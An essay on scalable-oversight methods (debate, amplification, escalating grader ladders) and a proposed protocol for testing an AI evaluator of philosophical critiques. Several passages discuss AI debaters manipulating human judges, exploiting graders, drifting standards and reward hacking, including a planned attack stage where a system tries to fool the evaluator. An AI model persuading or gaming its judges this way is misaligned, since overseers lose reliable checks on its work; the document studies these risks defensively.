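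Since then, models have become more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions. This makes it riskier to let one AI system argue unopposed before a human judge. But the result doesn't show whether AI systems persuade better when they are right, which is the main question when two equally persuasive systems debate each other. The answer may depend on the judge as much as on the debaters, since AI judges in earlier experiments fell for made-up policies.

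### Does philosophy need perfect answers?

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The paper sketches one for a hypothetical AI company that uses debate to train a system to do AI research inside the company. The argument assumes that the debaters don't hold back good strategies during training, that obfuscated arguments don't win, that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough, and that a small number of mistakes would do little damage.

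UK AISI doesn't think anyone could make a strong case along these lines yet. The sketch also restricts the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, which excludes much of moral philosophy.

Dai asked in the discussion below whether the team had considered his essay on metaphilosophy, which the 2018 debate paper had largely inspired. He worried that debaters would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered before. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow. Under time pressure, a judge might give a confused answer, or a debater might find a strange input that affects her the way a jailbreak affects a language model.

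Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He said debate might give an uncertain answer on questions too different from those people usually get right. If the most important questions were all of that kind, and the debaters had no way to build up to them from familiar ones, the method would not be competitive. He also suggested formalizing parts of a subject. People would check the formal rules on familiar questions, and the debate could then rely on those rules in place of some human judgments.

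UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, published soon afterwards, sets out the team's proposal for unreliable judges. The proposal assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Its protocol lets Bob overrule the human judge on any set of questions up to that share, so Alice can win only if her argument still holds without those answers.

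The idea is elegant, but it would severely restrict philosophical argument. If ε is 1 percent, Bob could overrule every human judgment about Gettier cases, since such cases must make up far less than 1 percent of the questions people consider. Alice could then never use the case of Smith's coins to show that justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. That is the right result if all humans share an illusion about such cases, but otherwise the protocol excludes one of the best arguments in modern philosophy. A commenter makes much the same objection using computer programs, arguing that the answers relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers, so Bob can reject them all.

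Another difficulty is that the 1 percent error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge who is right about 99 percent of the questions people normally ask could still be wrong about most of the questions trained debaters put to her, because they might steer towards the ones she gets wrong. The post acknowledges this problem but only partly resolves it.

The same discussion raises the problem of measuring ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. The proposed partial check is to use answers from larger teams of experts with more time, which can sometimes be more accurate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Debate would then be as cautious as it can be while the system still makes progress, but developers wouldn't know whether that was cautious enough.

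In response to the safety case, Dai also objected to formalization. He argued that philosophy is slow, so nobody could quickly become confident that a formal theory was correct, and he cited decision theory and Solomonoff induction as cases where promising formal answers later turned out to have flaws. AISI replied that both had stood the test of time in the way Newton's laws have, which are wrong but work across a wide range of conditions.

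Dai then restated his main worry, which is that human philosophy is path-dependent because people who accept mistaken ideas are hard to talk out of them. His examples were the split between analytic and continental philosophy and the many disputes within analytic philosophy where both sides stay confident. He hopes people can make progress if left to themselves, but the process seems fragile to him, and he doubts it could withstand much optimization pressure.

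In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This gives some support to the concern that a debater could sway a judge by choosing the order of its arguments. A debater with ten points to make can arrange them in more than 3.6 million orders, and training would favor whichever kind of order wins. Recursive debate offers some protection, because a fresh judge who sees only one small claim can't be misled by earlier rounds, but it can't remove the effects of her education.

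AISI answered that people may not need the best theory. Suppose they have a theory A that fails in extreme cases, while AI systems have discovered a better theory B that debate can't convey to people. People still know something about the conditions in which they have tested A. Debate might establish that a question falls outside those conditions, even if it can't establish the answer. People would then rely on A where it works and leave the other questions alone. This limits what they can use AI for. AISI also conceded that the approach would fail if only perfect solutions were good enough, for example because several AI systems were competing and theory B gave one of them a decisive edge.

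Dai had already pointed out that people can see formal theories go wrong on some questions without being able to say exactly where they are right. This seems to be the main difficulty. Physicists before Einstein could list the speeds at which they had tested Newton's laws, and the laws' accuracy turned out to depend on speed. But before 1963, a defender of justified true belief would probably not have thought to check for lucky coincidences, so she couldn't have warned that Smith's case was outside the tested range. Some theories have clearer limits. For example, people who use expected value to make decisions can be told to stop when the sums become infinite.

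AISI replied that philosophy was already in a similar position to physics before relativity, with known problems for the older theories and several candidates to replace them. Dai answered that decision theory is far more confusing than that.

Another commenter rejected the focus on philosophy and distinguished questions whose answers exist but are hard to find from questions that have no answer until people decide what they want. The first kind will also cause trouble for debate in technical subjects, probably sooner than in philosophy. The commenter put ethics and decision theory in the second kind and considered them a separate problem from getting debate to work.

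The distinction is useful, but a debate protocol provides no way to apply it. Some philosophers think there is a fact about whether Smith knows, and others think the word "knows" is not precise enough to settle it. A debate that reached this question would end with the judge's answer whichever group is right.

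## Amplification: breaking an evaluation into smaller judgments

Like debate, amplification helps a weak judge with an argument she can't assess alone. She puts smaller questions to separate copies of one model. Developers train that model to answer as she would if she had more help, whereas they reward models in a debate for winning.

### Delegate, imitate, repeat

The procedure that Christiano and colleagues proposed starts with a person and an untrained model:

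1. The person receives a question and asks several sub-questions. Copies of the model answer them, and she uses what they tell her to answer the original question.
2. Developers train the model to give her final answer directly, without the sub-questions.
3. She starts again with copies of the improved model.

At first the copies' answers are useless, so the model learns to answer only the questions the person could answer without help. Then she can split slightly harder questions into ones the copies can handle, and the model learns to answer those directly too. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

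*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. Training M to imitate Amp(M) also improves Amp(M), because Amp(M) includes M.

Amplification is attractive for philosophy because nobody has to know the correct answers in advance. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Beth Barnes explained that a good answer, by this standard, is the one a person would give if she could put sub-questions to copies of herself, who could do the same, and so on.

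Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. To find the item's place after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 8, then ask where an item in that place goes after 8 more. The model learned this from about 7,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas models trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because a short program did the splitting, the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up the questions they care about.

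### Gettier's critique in pieces

A judge who wants to know whether Smith's ten coins refute the definition of knowledge could delegate four questions.

| Question | Possible sub-questions | What a copy needs to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Smith's belief justified? | Did the president assure him that Jones would get the job? Did he count the coins? Does his conclusion follow? Does justification carry over to what he deduces? | The story, some logic and Gettier's two assumptions |
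| Is the belief true? | Who gets the job? How many coins does that man have? | The story |
| Is it knowledge? | None that clearly help | **An undivided intuition** |
| Does the definition say it is knowledge? | Does the belief meet all three conditions? Are they supposed to be enough? | The definition and the answers above |

The judge could split the third question into "is it luck that Smith's belief is true?" and "does luck of this kind rule out knowledge?", but this would replace an intuition about Smith's case with a less certain one about luck in general, since a detective who finds a letter by luck can still learn from it who did the murder. And one of the main reasons to think that luck of this kind rules out knowledge is that Smith doesn't seem to know.

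A bad split can also leave out a detail that the critique depends on. Suppose the judge asks a copy, "Smith has excellent evidence for a true belief. Does he know it?" The copy will probably say yes, because the question doesn't mention whose coins make the belief true. To include that detail, the judge has to realise that it matters, which is most of Gettier's insight.

Still, splitting up the evaluation shows exactly where it relies on intuition. The judge could ask many people whether Smith knows, or report that the critique succeeds if he doesn't. Rating the critique's strength also involves looking for small repairs to the definition, which is easy to divide into smaller tasks. Ten copies can each propose a repair while ten others look for counterexamples.

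### People judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought tested decomposition with people before language models were good enough to take part. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, presented the experiments as a way to learn whether amplification and debate are viable.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert wrote a claim that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert supported this claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step each, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some rated how likely the main claim was, assuming the smaller claims were true, while others rated a smaller claim from the quotations. An argument passed only if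 every step passed.

The arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and each step got about seven or eight judgments. The table compares this version with two simpler ones.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

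These figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing which claims were true. Even the judges in the top row, who had no basis for judging the claims, appear to do slightly better than chance. With a different cut-off, accuracy in the bottom row falls to 55 percent. Ought concedes that the results don't show whether smaller claims worked better than quotations alone, the comparison that matters most for amplification.

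Ought examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted at one setting, and in eight cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims supporting it were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited the film was spreading. None of them showed that he was glad the political statement was spreading, and in fact he was glad about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. Philosophical arguments often have gaps like this, as the critique about full justification does.

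Better judges might have noticed that gap, because they had all the information they needed. But no judge could have caught another kind of mistake. A review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high school students. Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older, but no short quotation did. The same problem would arise with a philosopher who states a bold thesis on page 2 and gradually narrows it over the next thirty pages.

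### Turning prose into premises

Language models can now do some of the work that Ought's experts did by hand. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) reports good results from simply prompting a model in stages, starting with the conclusion.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate system called GAAR. A language model looks for fallacies, lists the argument's stated and unstated premises, and translates them into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks logic mechanically, tests whether the premises imply the conclusion and deletes premises that no proof uses. The model then translates the result back into English, and an AI judge checks that it is accurate, complete and free of padding. If the reconstruction fails a check, the system tries again with feedback. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes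 an earlier version designed for criticisms in reviews of AI conference papers. That version often distorted arguments from other fields by forcing them into deductive form.

All of GAAR's reconstructions were valid, meaning that the premises implied the conclusion. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to do the same job at its highest reasoning setting, 81 percent of its reconstructions were valid. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which version was more faithful to the original text, it chose GAAR's in only 51 percent of the cases that weren't ties. Even this small lead is doubtful, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also produced GAAR's versions.

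Validity is also easy to get. When an argument isn't deductive, GAAR can add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Any argument, however bad, passes the solver with that addition. Someone still has to judge the added premise, which is about as hard as judging the original argument.

Gettier's argument needs no such help. Smith has a justified true belief but doesn't have knowledge, so justified true belief isn't enough for knowledge. A solver can confirm that this argument is valid, so the judge can concentrate on the premises. The critique about full justification relies on a false premise about the definition. A good reconstruction would state that premise explicitly, so a debater wouldn't have to point it out.

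But a reconstruction might also add the premise that people plainly know things, which would make the critique much better than the one its author wrote. Gregor Betz, who worked on GAAR and has taught critical thinking for more than 20 years, discusses this difficulty in *Argunauts* (2025), a plan for training models to analyse arguments. He thinks there is no uniquely correct reconstruction, because making an argument more plausible usually makes the reconstruction less faithful to the text. An evaluator that works from a reconstruction can therefore give a high score to an argument that isn't in the text.

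Ryu and colleagues also used GAAR to produce a training set of 3,175 arguments with their premises. About 41 percent of the premises were unstated in the original. Small models trained on this set before being trained on seven reasoning tasks mostly did better at those tasks. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on legal reasoning rose from 54.7 to 62.9. The gains in judging argument quality were smaller and harder to interpret. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training first on the arguments alone worked about as well on all three quality tests as training on them with their premises listed.

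The models practised reconstructing arguments but then answered in the usual way. None of the seven tasks used philosophers' ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether judging premises one at a time produces better verdicts on the whole argument, which is what amplification needs.

### Insight that may not divide

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an objection to amplification. (HCH is the name for the ideal tree of copies that Barnes described.) Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about house numbers and immediately gave a formula that solved every version of it. Asked how, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to him. Breaking his reasoning into explicit steps may be enough to verify his results, nearly all of which mathematicians have since proved. But according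 to the post, there is no reason to think that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led him to those results.

A commenter guesses that the copies could study how such a mind works and then reason the same way. This might take them an enormous amount of time, because they would have to work out a process that nobody designed to be understood.

This is less reassuring for an evaluator than it sounds. Although an evaluator only has to verify, the verdict on Smith has no proof to check step by step, so checking it also takes some of the intuition.

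Amplification can still work when the intuition is quick. Some questions can stay undivided as long as a person can answer them, and most people can answer "does Smith know?" in a minute. Slow intuitions are harder to handle, because a philosopher who has thought about a moral theory for years may come to feel that it misdescribes friendship without being able to point to a false sentence. Ought met a mild version of this problem with a film review that was clearly positive when read as a whole paragraph, although no single sentence conveyed much.

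Christiano and colleagues partly address this by noting that developers discard the tree of sub-questions after training, and that the model may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which would make it faster and more flexible. But its training target is still the answer that the person and the copies reached by answering sub-questions, so the model has no obvious way to learn an insight missing from that answer.

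### Small errors in a large tree

Suppose the judge splits a question into four, copies of the judge split each of those into four, and so on. Suppose also that the final answer is right only if all n of the smallest questions are answered correctly. If each is answered correctly with probability p, mistakes are independent, and combining the answers adds no mistakes, the final answer is right with probability pⁿ.

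| Levels of splitting | Smallest questions | Final answer right if p = 99% | Final answer right if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% | 98% |
| 3 | 64 | 53% | 94% |
| 4 | 256 | 8% | 77% |

Ought's judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, with about 4.2 steps per claim. We would expect that result if a sound step passed about 81 percent of the time, well below 99 percent. At that rate, a true claim that needed 20 steps would pass less than 2 percent of the time.

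The obvious remedy is to have three copies of the model answer each question and take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, this reduces an error rate of 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the final answer with 64 questions is right 98 percent of the time instead of 53 percent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three copies share half of their errors, the final answer is right only about 72 percent of the time.

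Checking for conflicts also helps. In one toy problem, the program had to find the shortest route between two points. It tested whether the suggested next point was connected to the starting point and answered "?" if it wasn't, so a bad suggestion went no further. An evaluator could likewise stop when one copy says that Smith is justified and another says that he isn't. This check would miss mistakes that are consistent with everything else.

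Many arguments also don't depend on every piece, such as those that rest on several independent objections. Amplification can be useful in training without being reliable, because the answers to the sub-questions only have to help somewhat. If a model is right 40 percent of the time alone and 53 percent of the time with a tree of copies, it can still learn from the tree's answers. But someone deciding whether to trust a verdict needs to know how often the tree is right, not how much it improves on the model alone.

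### A thousand copies of one philosopher

Copying a judge also copies her blind spots. If developers had amplified a logical positivist in 1935, her copies would have applied the positivists' principle about meaning to each sentence of a book on metaphysics, and none would have objected to the result. More copies would have made her more thorough and probably more confident.

Amplification could also have corrected the positivist judge's mistake. Suppose one copy of her asks whether experience could verify the positivists' principle, and another asks whether the principle is true by definition. Honest copies might well both answer no, and she would then have to conclude that the principle is meaningless by its own standard. Extra thinking time can expose a mistake when the judge already accepts everything needed to refute it.

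Amplification works only if somebody asks the relevant question, but the copies ask the kinds of questions the original judge would ask. A thousand copies of a philosopher in 1960 might still have missed cases like Smith's, though they would have had far more time to hit on one. Developers could improve the odds by copying several philosophers who disagree, which would remove blind spots that only some of them have.

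Dai's worry that some questions could corrupt the judge applies here too, because one copy convinced by a bad argument could pass it on to the rest. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, a commenter replies to him that the person and the AI could postpone risky questions until they had worked out which ones are safe. They would need to recognise risky questions before finishing that work, but this may be easier than answering them, just as a person can refuse to read propaganda without first refuting it.

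### The escalating ladder

Amplification gives one judge more and more help, whereas the plan that Bentham's Bulldog calls the escalating ladder replaces the judge. Human philosophers grade AI systems for philosophical skill, and developers modify the systems to score better, until some of them are better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on.

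The ladder works only if each generation of systems can recognise work better than its own, which is more plausible for spotting a good objection than for certifying that an argument has no flaws. Developers also need a way to use grades to improve the systems without teaching them to exploit the graders. Bentham's Bulldog allows one exception to the rule that graders should ignore conclusions, which is when a conclusion is so wrong that the reasoning must have gone badly astray, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception is risky for later generations, because a grader that finds a new conclusion absurd may have caught a mistake or may be rejecting good work, as a positivist would reject good metaphysics.

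Amplification could make each step easier. A grader that can consult a hundred copies of itself has a better chance of accurately judging a system slightly more skilled than itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a similar arrangement, in which a person helped by the current model inspects the model as training changes it.

Drift in the graders' standards would be hard for the graders themselves to notice. Suppose the human graders slightly overrate fine distinctions. The first AI systems then draw a few too many. When those systems become graders, they rate that number as acceptable and give a little extra credit for more. After ten generations the work may be full of pointless distinctions, and every generation will have approved of the next, because the graders' standards changed along with the work.

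Comparing each generation only with the previous one wouldn't reveal this drift. Suppose each generation's ratings correlate at 0.98 with the previous generation's, and the changes at each step are unrelated to earlier ones. Each comparison would show close agreement, but the correlation with the original philosophers' ratings would fall to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, after 10 generations and to about 0.50 after 34.

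Comparing each generation of evaluators with the original philosophers would show how its judgments had changed but not whether they had become worse, since evaluators much better than people would also disagree with the philosophers. Developers could keep retesting the evaluators on arguments that people can judge with confidence. This would catch drift on those arguments but miss drift that occurred only on arguments beyond human ability.

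Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders and trusting them where they converge, reasoning that people competent enough in biology can see that evolution is true, and philosophy may work the same way. This would be more convincing if the ladders started from philosophers who disagreed. If a ladder started by Kantians and one started by utilitarians reached the same moral theory, the initial graders' sympathies would be a poor explanation for the agreement. The two ladders could still share a mistake from their training text. And if they ended up far apart, nobody could tell from the comparison which had drifted, or whether there was a right answer.

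## Designing a demonstration for a skeptic

Two ladders that reach the same result would reassure some people who distrust AI evaluators but not others, because people distrust them for different reasons. A philosopher who thinks arguments have no objective quality needs a different demonstration from one who suspects the system memorized the literature.

### Five doubts

Some skeptics think there is no fact about whether an argument is good, and that calling it good only reports a reader's approval. No experiment can refute this view outright, but if it were true, people who reject a critique's conclusion would probably score the critique much lower than people who accept the conclusion. If both groups give similar scores, and both give lower scores when someone secretly adds a flaw to the critique, they are probably responding to something in the text. A skeptic can still call this a shared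 human habit, but she would have to say the same about the grading of student essays, so her objection would not be specific to AI.

Other skeptics accept that some arguments are better than others but think the system has copied one group's taste. LMCA is open to this doubt because one person supplied most of its ratings. Others suspect that an evaluator recalls known critiques, or that it will fail once somebody optimizes against it. Researchers can test all these suspicions fairly directly.

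The hardest doubt to resolve is that an AI evaluator may fail where experts cannot check it. No current test resolves this doubt, because a test needs an answer key and nobody can write one for such cases. The nearest substitute is sandwiching, in which non-experts judge arguments with an AI system's help and researchers compare the non-experts' judgments with those of experts.

| Doubt | Test | What a pass leaves open |
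|---|---|---|
| There is no fact to match | Raters who accept the conclusion and raters who reject it; planted flaws | Whether standards that all humans share are right |
| It copies one circle's taste | Raters chosen by the skeptic | Prejudices of the whole profession |
| It recalls known critiques | Critiques written for the test | New texts that repeat old ideas |
| It fails once optimized against | A second system that looks for bad critiques with high scores | Attacks that nobody tried |
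| It fails where experts cannot check | None, though sandwiching comes closest | Most of the doubt |

A single protocol could address every doubt in the table except the last.

### Choosing topics and raters

The developers first freeze the evaluator, including its instructions, and give a copy to someone both sides trust. The skeptic then chooses half the topics and half the raters, and the developers choose the rest. The organizers report the results for each half separately. If the evaluator passes with the developers' raters but fails with the skeptic's, it has probably learned the tastes of one group.

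Because the evaluator can no longer change, the skeptic can target its weak spots. For example, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presume human feelings and perceptions, which software lacks. Someone who believes this should choose aesthetics and moral philosophy, and write down how much worse she expects the evaluator to do there than in decision theory. If it did equally well, any lack of feelings wouldn't have stopped it from judging the arguments. Human raters may agree less about beauty than about decision theory, so she should predict how far the evaluator will fall behind people on each topic.

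Twenty-four raters who each score 100 critiques can provide six ratings for each of 400 critiques, three from each side. At the pace of LMCA's raters, this would take each person between 8 and 25 hours and cost between $20,000 and $60,000 in total at $100 an hour. Each rater reads the critiques in a different random order, and nobody discusses them until all the scores are in. Before scoring, the raters fill out a questionnaire about which positions they accept, so the organizers can compare the scores of people who disagree about a conclusion.

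### Writing new critiques

The organizers commission 100 new positions and four critiques of each. Philosophers and graduate students write half the critiques, and several language models write the other half. Nobody posts the texts online or runs the evaluator on them before the test, because a company that received them early could train on them.

An unpublished critique can still repeat a published idea. For example, replacing the ten coins in Gettier's example with seven keys would produce a new text with the same argument. Each critique's author therefore names the closest published critique they know of, and a philosopher who isn't one of the raters judges how much the new critique adds to it. If the evaluator does as well as people on familiar ideas but worse than them on original ones, it was probably relying on memory.

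An editor also copies 50 critiques and plants one flaw in each copy. The evaluator should rate the original above the flawed copy, whichever comes first.

### What an author's name is worth

Eric Schwitzgebel, who ran the experiments on order effects with Cushman, thinks human authorship is itself a reason to take a philosophical text seriously. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he argues that philosophers have little time and can't check every detail outside their own specialty, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. An expert's authorship is such evidence, and would be even if an AI system had produced exactly the same words. Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he thinks authorship should affect whether a reader expects it to be sound before she has worked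 through it.

He also thinks experts choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Approving a machine-written sentence doesn't replace writing one, because a reader easily accepts an approximate word when she would have looked for a better one in her own writing.

One commenter, Dale Miller, replies that publication in a journal like Ethics is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Another answers that quality varies dramatically even in the top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any referee. Miller agrees that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he isn't sure how much he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

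Schwitzgebel's argument is a good reason to hide authorship in a test of evaluators. If a name is evidence of quality, sensible raters who see it will use it, and their scores will partly measure how good they expect humans and machines to be. Seeing the name may also change how they read. A commenter in the same discussion says they found a passage by Claude hard to follow and had no confidence that it made sense, whereas they had always assumed that understanding a human author would be worth the effort. A rater who thinks this way would work harder to understand the human critiques and would probably score them higher.

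These expectations have some basis. David Strohmaier reports in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. The philosopher Graham Harman, commenting on Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), writes that articles he suspects AI wrote generally have faults that would lead him to reject them anyway. A rater who doesn't know which critiques are AI-written can still penalise those faults where they appear, but can't mark a critique down because other AI-written work is worse.

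When the author is hidden, however, raters may give up too soon on a difficult critique that deserves the effort. The organizers can reduce this problem by asking raters to spend at least five minutes on each critique and to summarize its main claim in one sentence before scoring it.

Schwitzgebel's point about word choice is harder to accommodate. Raters can recognize machine prose, so the organizers have to equalize style as well as remove the authors' names. But if the quality of an expert's argument depends partly on its exact wording, rewriting it will lose some of that quality. Having a language model rewrite every critique would be the worst option, since they would all then contain a machine's word choices. It would be better for one human editor to bring the critiques to a similar length and format, changing as little as possible, and for the human authors to check the results.

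The organizers could also measure how much damage the editing does by having additional raters score the original versions of 50 human-written and 50 machine-written critiques. If editing lowered the scores of only the human-written ones, that would support Schwitzgebel and show that the editor had changed too much.

After scoring, the raters guess who wrote each critique, because the disguise probably won't be perfect. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and asked experts on Dennett to pick his real answer out of five. The experts were right about half the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Newer models write much better than GPT-3, but philosophers have had several years to learn what machine prose looks like. The organizers should therefore report results separately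 for the critiques whose authorship raters guessed wrong.

Philosophers' opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they will rate its work blind. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years. Justin Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* that the participants consistently denied in interviews that AI had any philosophical standing, but that when they rated anonymous answers, they credited the AI answers with forms of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. Sixteen people is a small sample, and an original answer isn't necessarily right. But if raters' opinions of AI can differ from their blind ratings of its work, a test that shows them the author will measure some mixture of the two.

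### Comparing the evaluator with a left-out expert

A correlation of 0.75 with the experts' average rating is hard to interpret alone, because noise in the ratings would lower even a perfect evaluator's correlation. The organizers therefore compare the evaluator with a person doing the same job. For each critique, they set aside one of the six expert ratings and average the other five. They then measure how well that average correlates with the left-out ratings and with the evaluator's. They repeat this with each rater left out in turn.

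If any two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, a left-out expert's expected correlation with the average of k others is

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

If r, the correlation between two experts' ratings, is 0.6, a typical expert's ratings would correlate at 0.73 with the average of five others. An evaluator that scored 0.75 would match the experts slightly better than a typical colleague does, but fall well short of the 0.94 that a perfect evaluator would reach. Some of the 24 raters would also do better than it.

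Both sides have to agree before the test on what counts as a pass, because someone who already knows the result can nearly always find a standard that the system meets or misses. In the study by Meng and colleagues, participants drew sharper boundaries around genuine philosophy as they came to recognise what AI could do. Weinberg mentions that they may have been moving the goalposts defensively, though the researchers prefer the kinder explanation that the study made participants think harder about what philosophy is.

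Developers can have the opposite problem. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that investigates sources, develops arguments and examines objections to reach an answer. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have a working prototype and are asking philosophers to help work out when such a system would count as a success. They are right to ask, but their current aim, a standard "demanding enough to challenge the best philosophers working on the question", isn't precise enough for anyone to say that Pensatura has failed to meet it.

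Reasonable pass marks for the evaluator would be:

- its correlation with the experts is no more than 0.05 below a left-out expert's, even at the unfavorable end of the 95 percent interval for the difference;
- it also keeps up with a left-out expert when the organizers use only the skeptic's raters, and when they use only critiques by people;
- it clearly beats a simple program that sees only a critique's length, layout and vocabulary.

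### How many critiques the test needs

Even if the evaluator's true correlation with the experts stayed the same, a different set of critiques would give a somewhat different result. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to convert the correlation r with Fisher's formula,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

because z has an approximately normal error with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of critiques. For r = 0.75, z is 0.973. With 400 critiques, the standard deviation is about 0.050, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.875 to 1.071. Converting back gives a correlation between about 0.70 and 0.79.

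| Number of critiques | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| 1,600 | 0.73 to 0.77 |

With 50 critiques, an evaluator that scored 0.75 could be much worse or much better than a typical expert. Going from 400 critiques to 1,600 would halve the width of the confidence interval, but that is probably not worth collecting four times as many ratings.

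The pass mark depends on the difference between the evaluator's score and the left-out expert's. The organizers score both on the same critiques, so some of the luck cancels out. With 400 critiques and the correlations above, the difference is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. An evaluator that scored 0.75 against an expert's 0.73 would pass, because the difference could plausibly be as low as −0.03 but not −0.05. That result would not be enough to claim that the evaluator had beaten the experts.

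The calculation treats the 400 critiques as independent, but each position has four. An evaluator that misunderstands a position may misjudge all four critiques of it. If its errors on critiques of the same position correlated at 0.5, the 400 critiques would be equivalent to about 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 0.67 and 0.81. So if the organizers can afford more writing, they should commission more positions and fewer critiques of each.

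The 24 raters are also a sample, so however many critiques they read, their ratings can't show very precisely how the evaluator would compare with philosophers in general.

Much smaller tests can still have clear rules. *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a prediction site, described a plan for three judges with philosophical training to each rank one AI-generated idea alongside three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Announcing the plan in advance is a strength, but if the judges ranked the ideas at random, all three would still put the AI's idea in their top two one time in eight.

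### Paying a system to cheat

So far, nobody has written critiques to fool the evaluator. In the next stage, a second system tries to win high scores with bad arguments. It receives 100 new positions and unlimited access to the evaluator's scores. It can write thousands of critiques and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train on the scores. The organizers publish how much computing it used, because an evaluator that isn't fooled in 100 attempts per position may still be fooled in 100,000. People with no stake in the evaluator's success should run the attack, and the skeptic should be allowed to try to fool the evaluator herself.

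With each critique, the attacker submits a sealed note that explains the flaw. For example, the flaw might be that the critique argues against a claim that isn't part of the position. Experts first rate the critique among honest ones that the evaluator scored equally highly, without seeing the note. Then they open the note, decide whether the flaw is real, and rate the critique again.

Without the notes, a bad critique that fooled both the evaluator and the experts would count as a good one. The notes also let the organizers look for flaws that the evaluator catches and people miss. To do this, they need a random sample of the drafts that the attacker discarded because of low scores. If the experts liked one of these drafts, changed their minds after reading the note, and saw that the evaluator's written assessment described the same flaw, then the evaluator had caught something they missed.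 A few dozen such cases would be good evidence that the evaluator can help experts, though only with flaws that experts can recognise once somebody points them out.

Even if the evaluator caught every real flaw in the 100 submitted critiques, the attacker's true success rate could still be about 3 percent. An attacker with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 3 percent rate might be acceptable for someone who wants the evaluator to pick the best of ten critiques, but it would be far too high for a developer who planned to train a model on millions of scores, because reward hacking would make the successful trick more common.

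Using AI graders at this stage would be much cheaper. Cooper and colleagues show a model three rated critiques of a position, have it rate a fourth written by another model, and report fairly accurate results. Such a grader could help an attacker discard hopeless drafts, but it can't provide the final verdict, because a skeptic who doubts one AI evaluator has little reason to trust another. The same problem affects *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), in which Takeshita and Matsuda describe a system that writes commentaries on philosophy papers. They used language models to check the commentaries and concluded that the arguments were reasonably coherent and well organized, which may be informative to someone who already trusts such graders.

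### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Sandwiching gets its name because the AI system's ability at the task falls between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the results. The non-experts stand in for future philosophers faced with arguments beyond their ability, and the experts' verdicts are treated as correct. If non-experts can use the system to reach the same verdicts as the experts, perhaps experts could use a stronger system to reach verdicts that nobody can check today.

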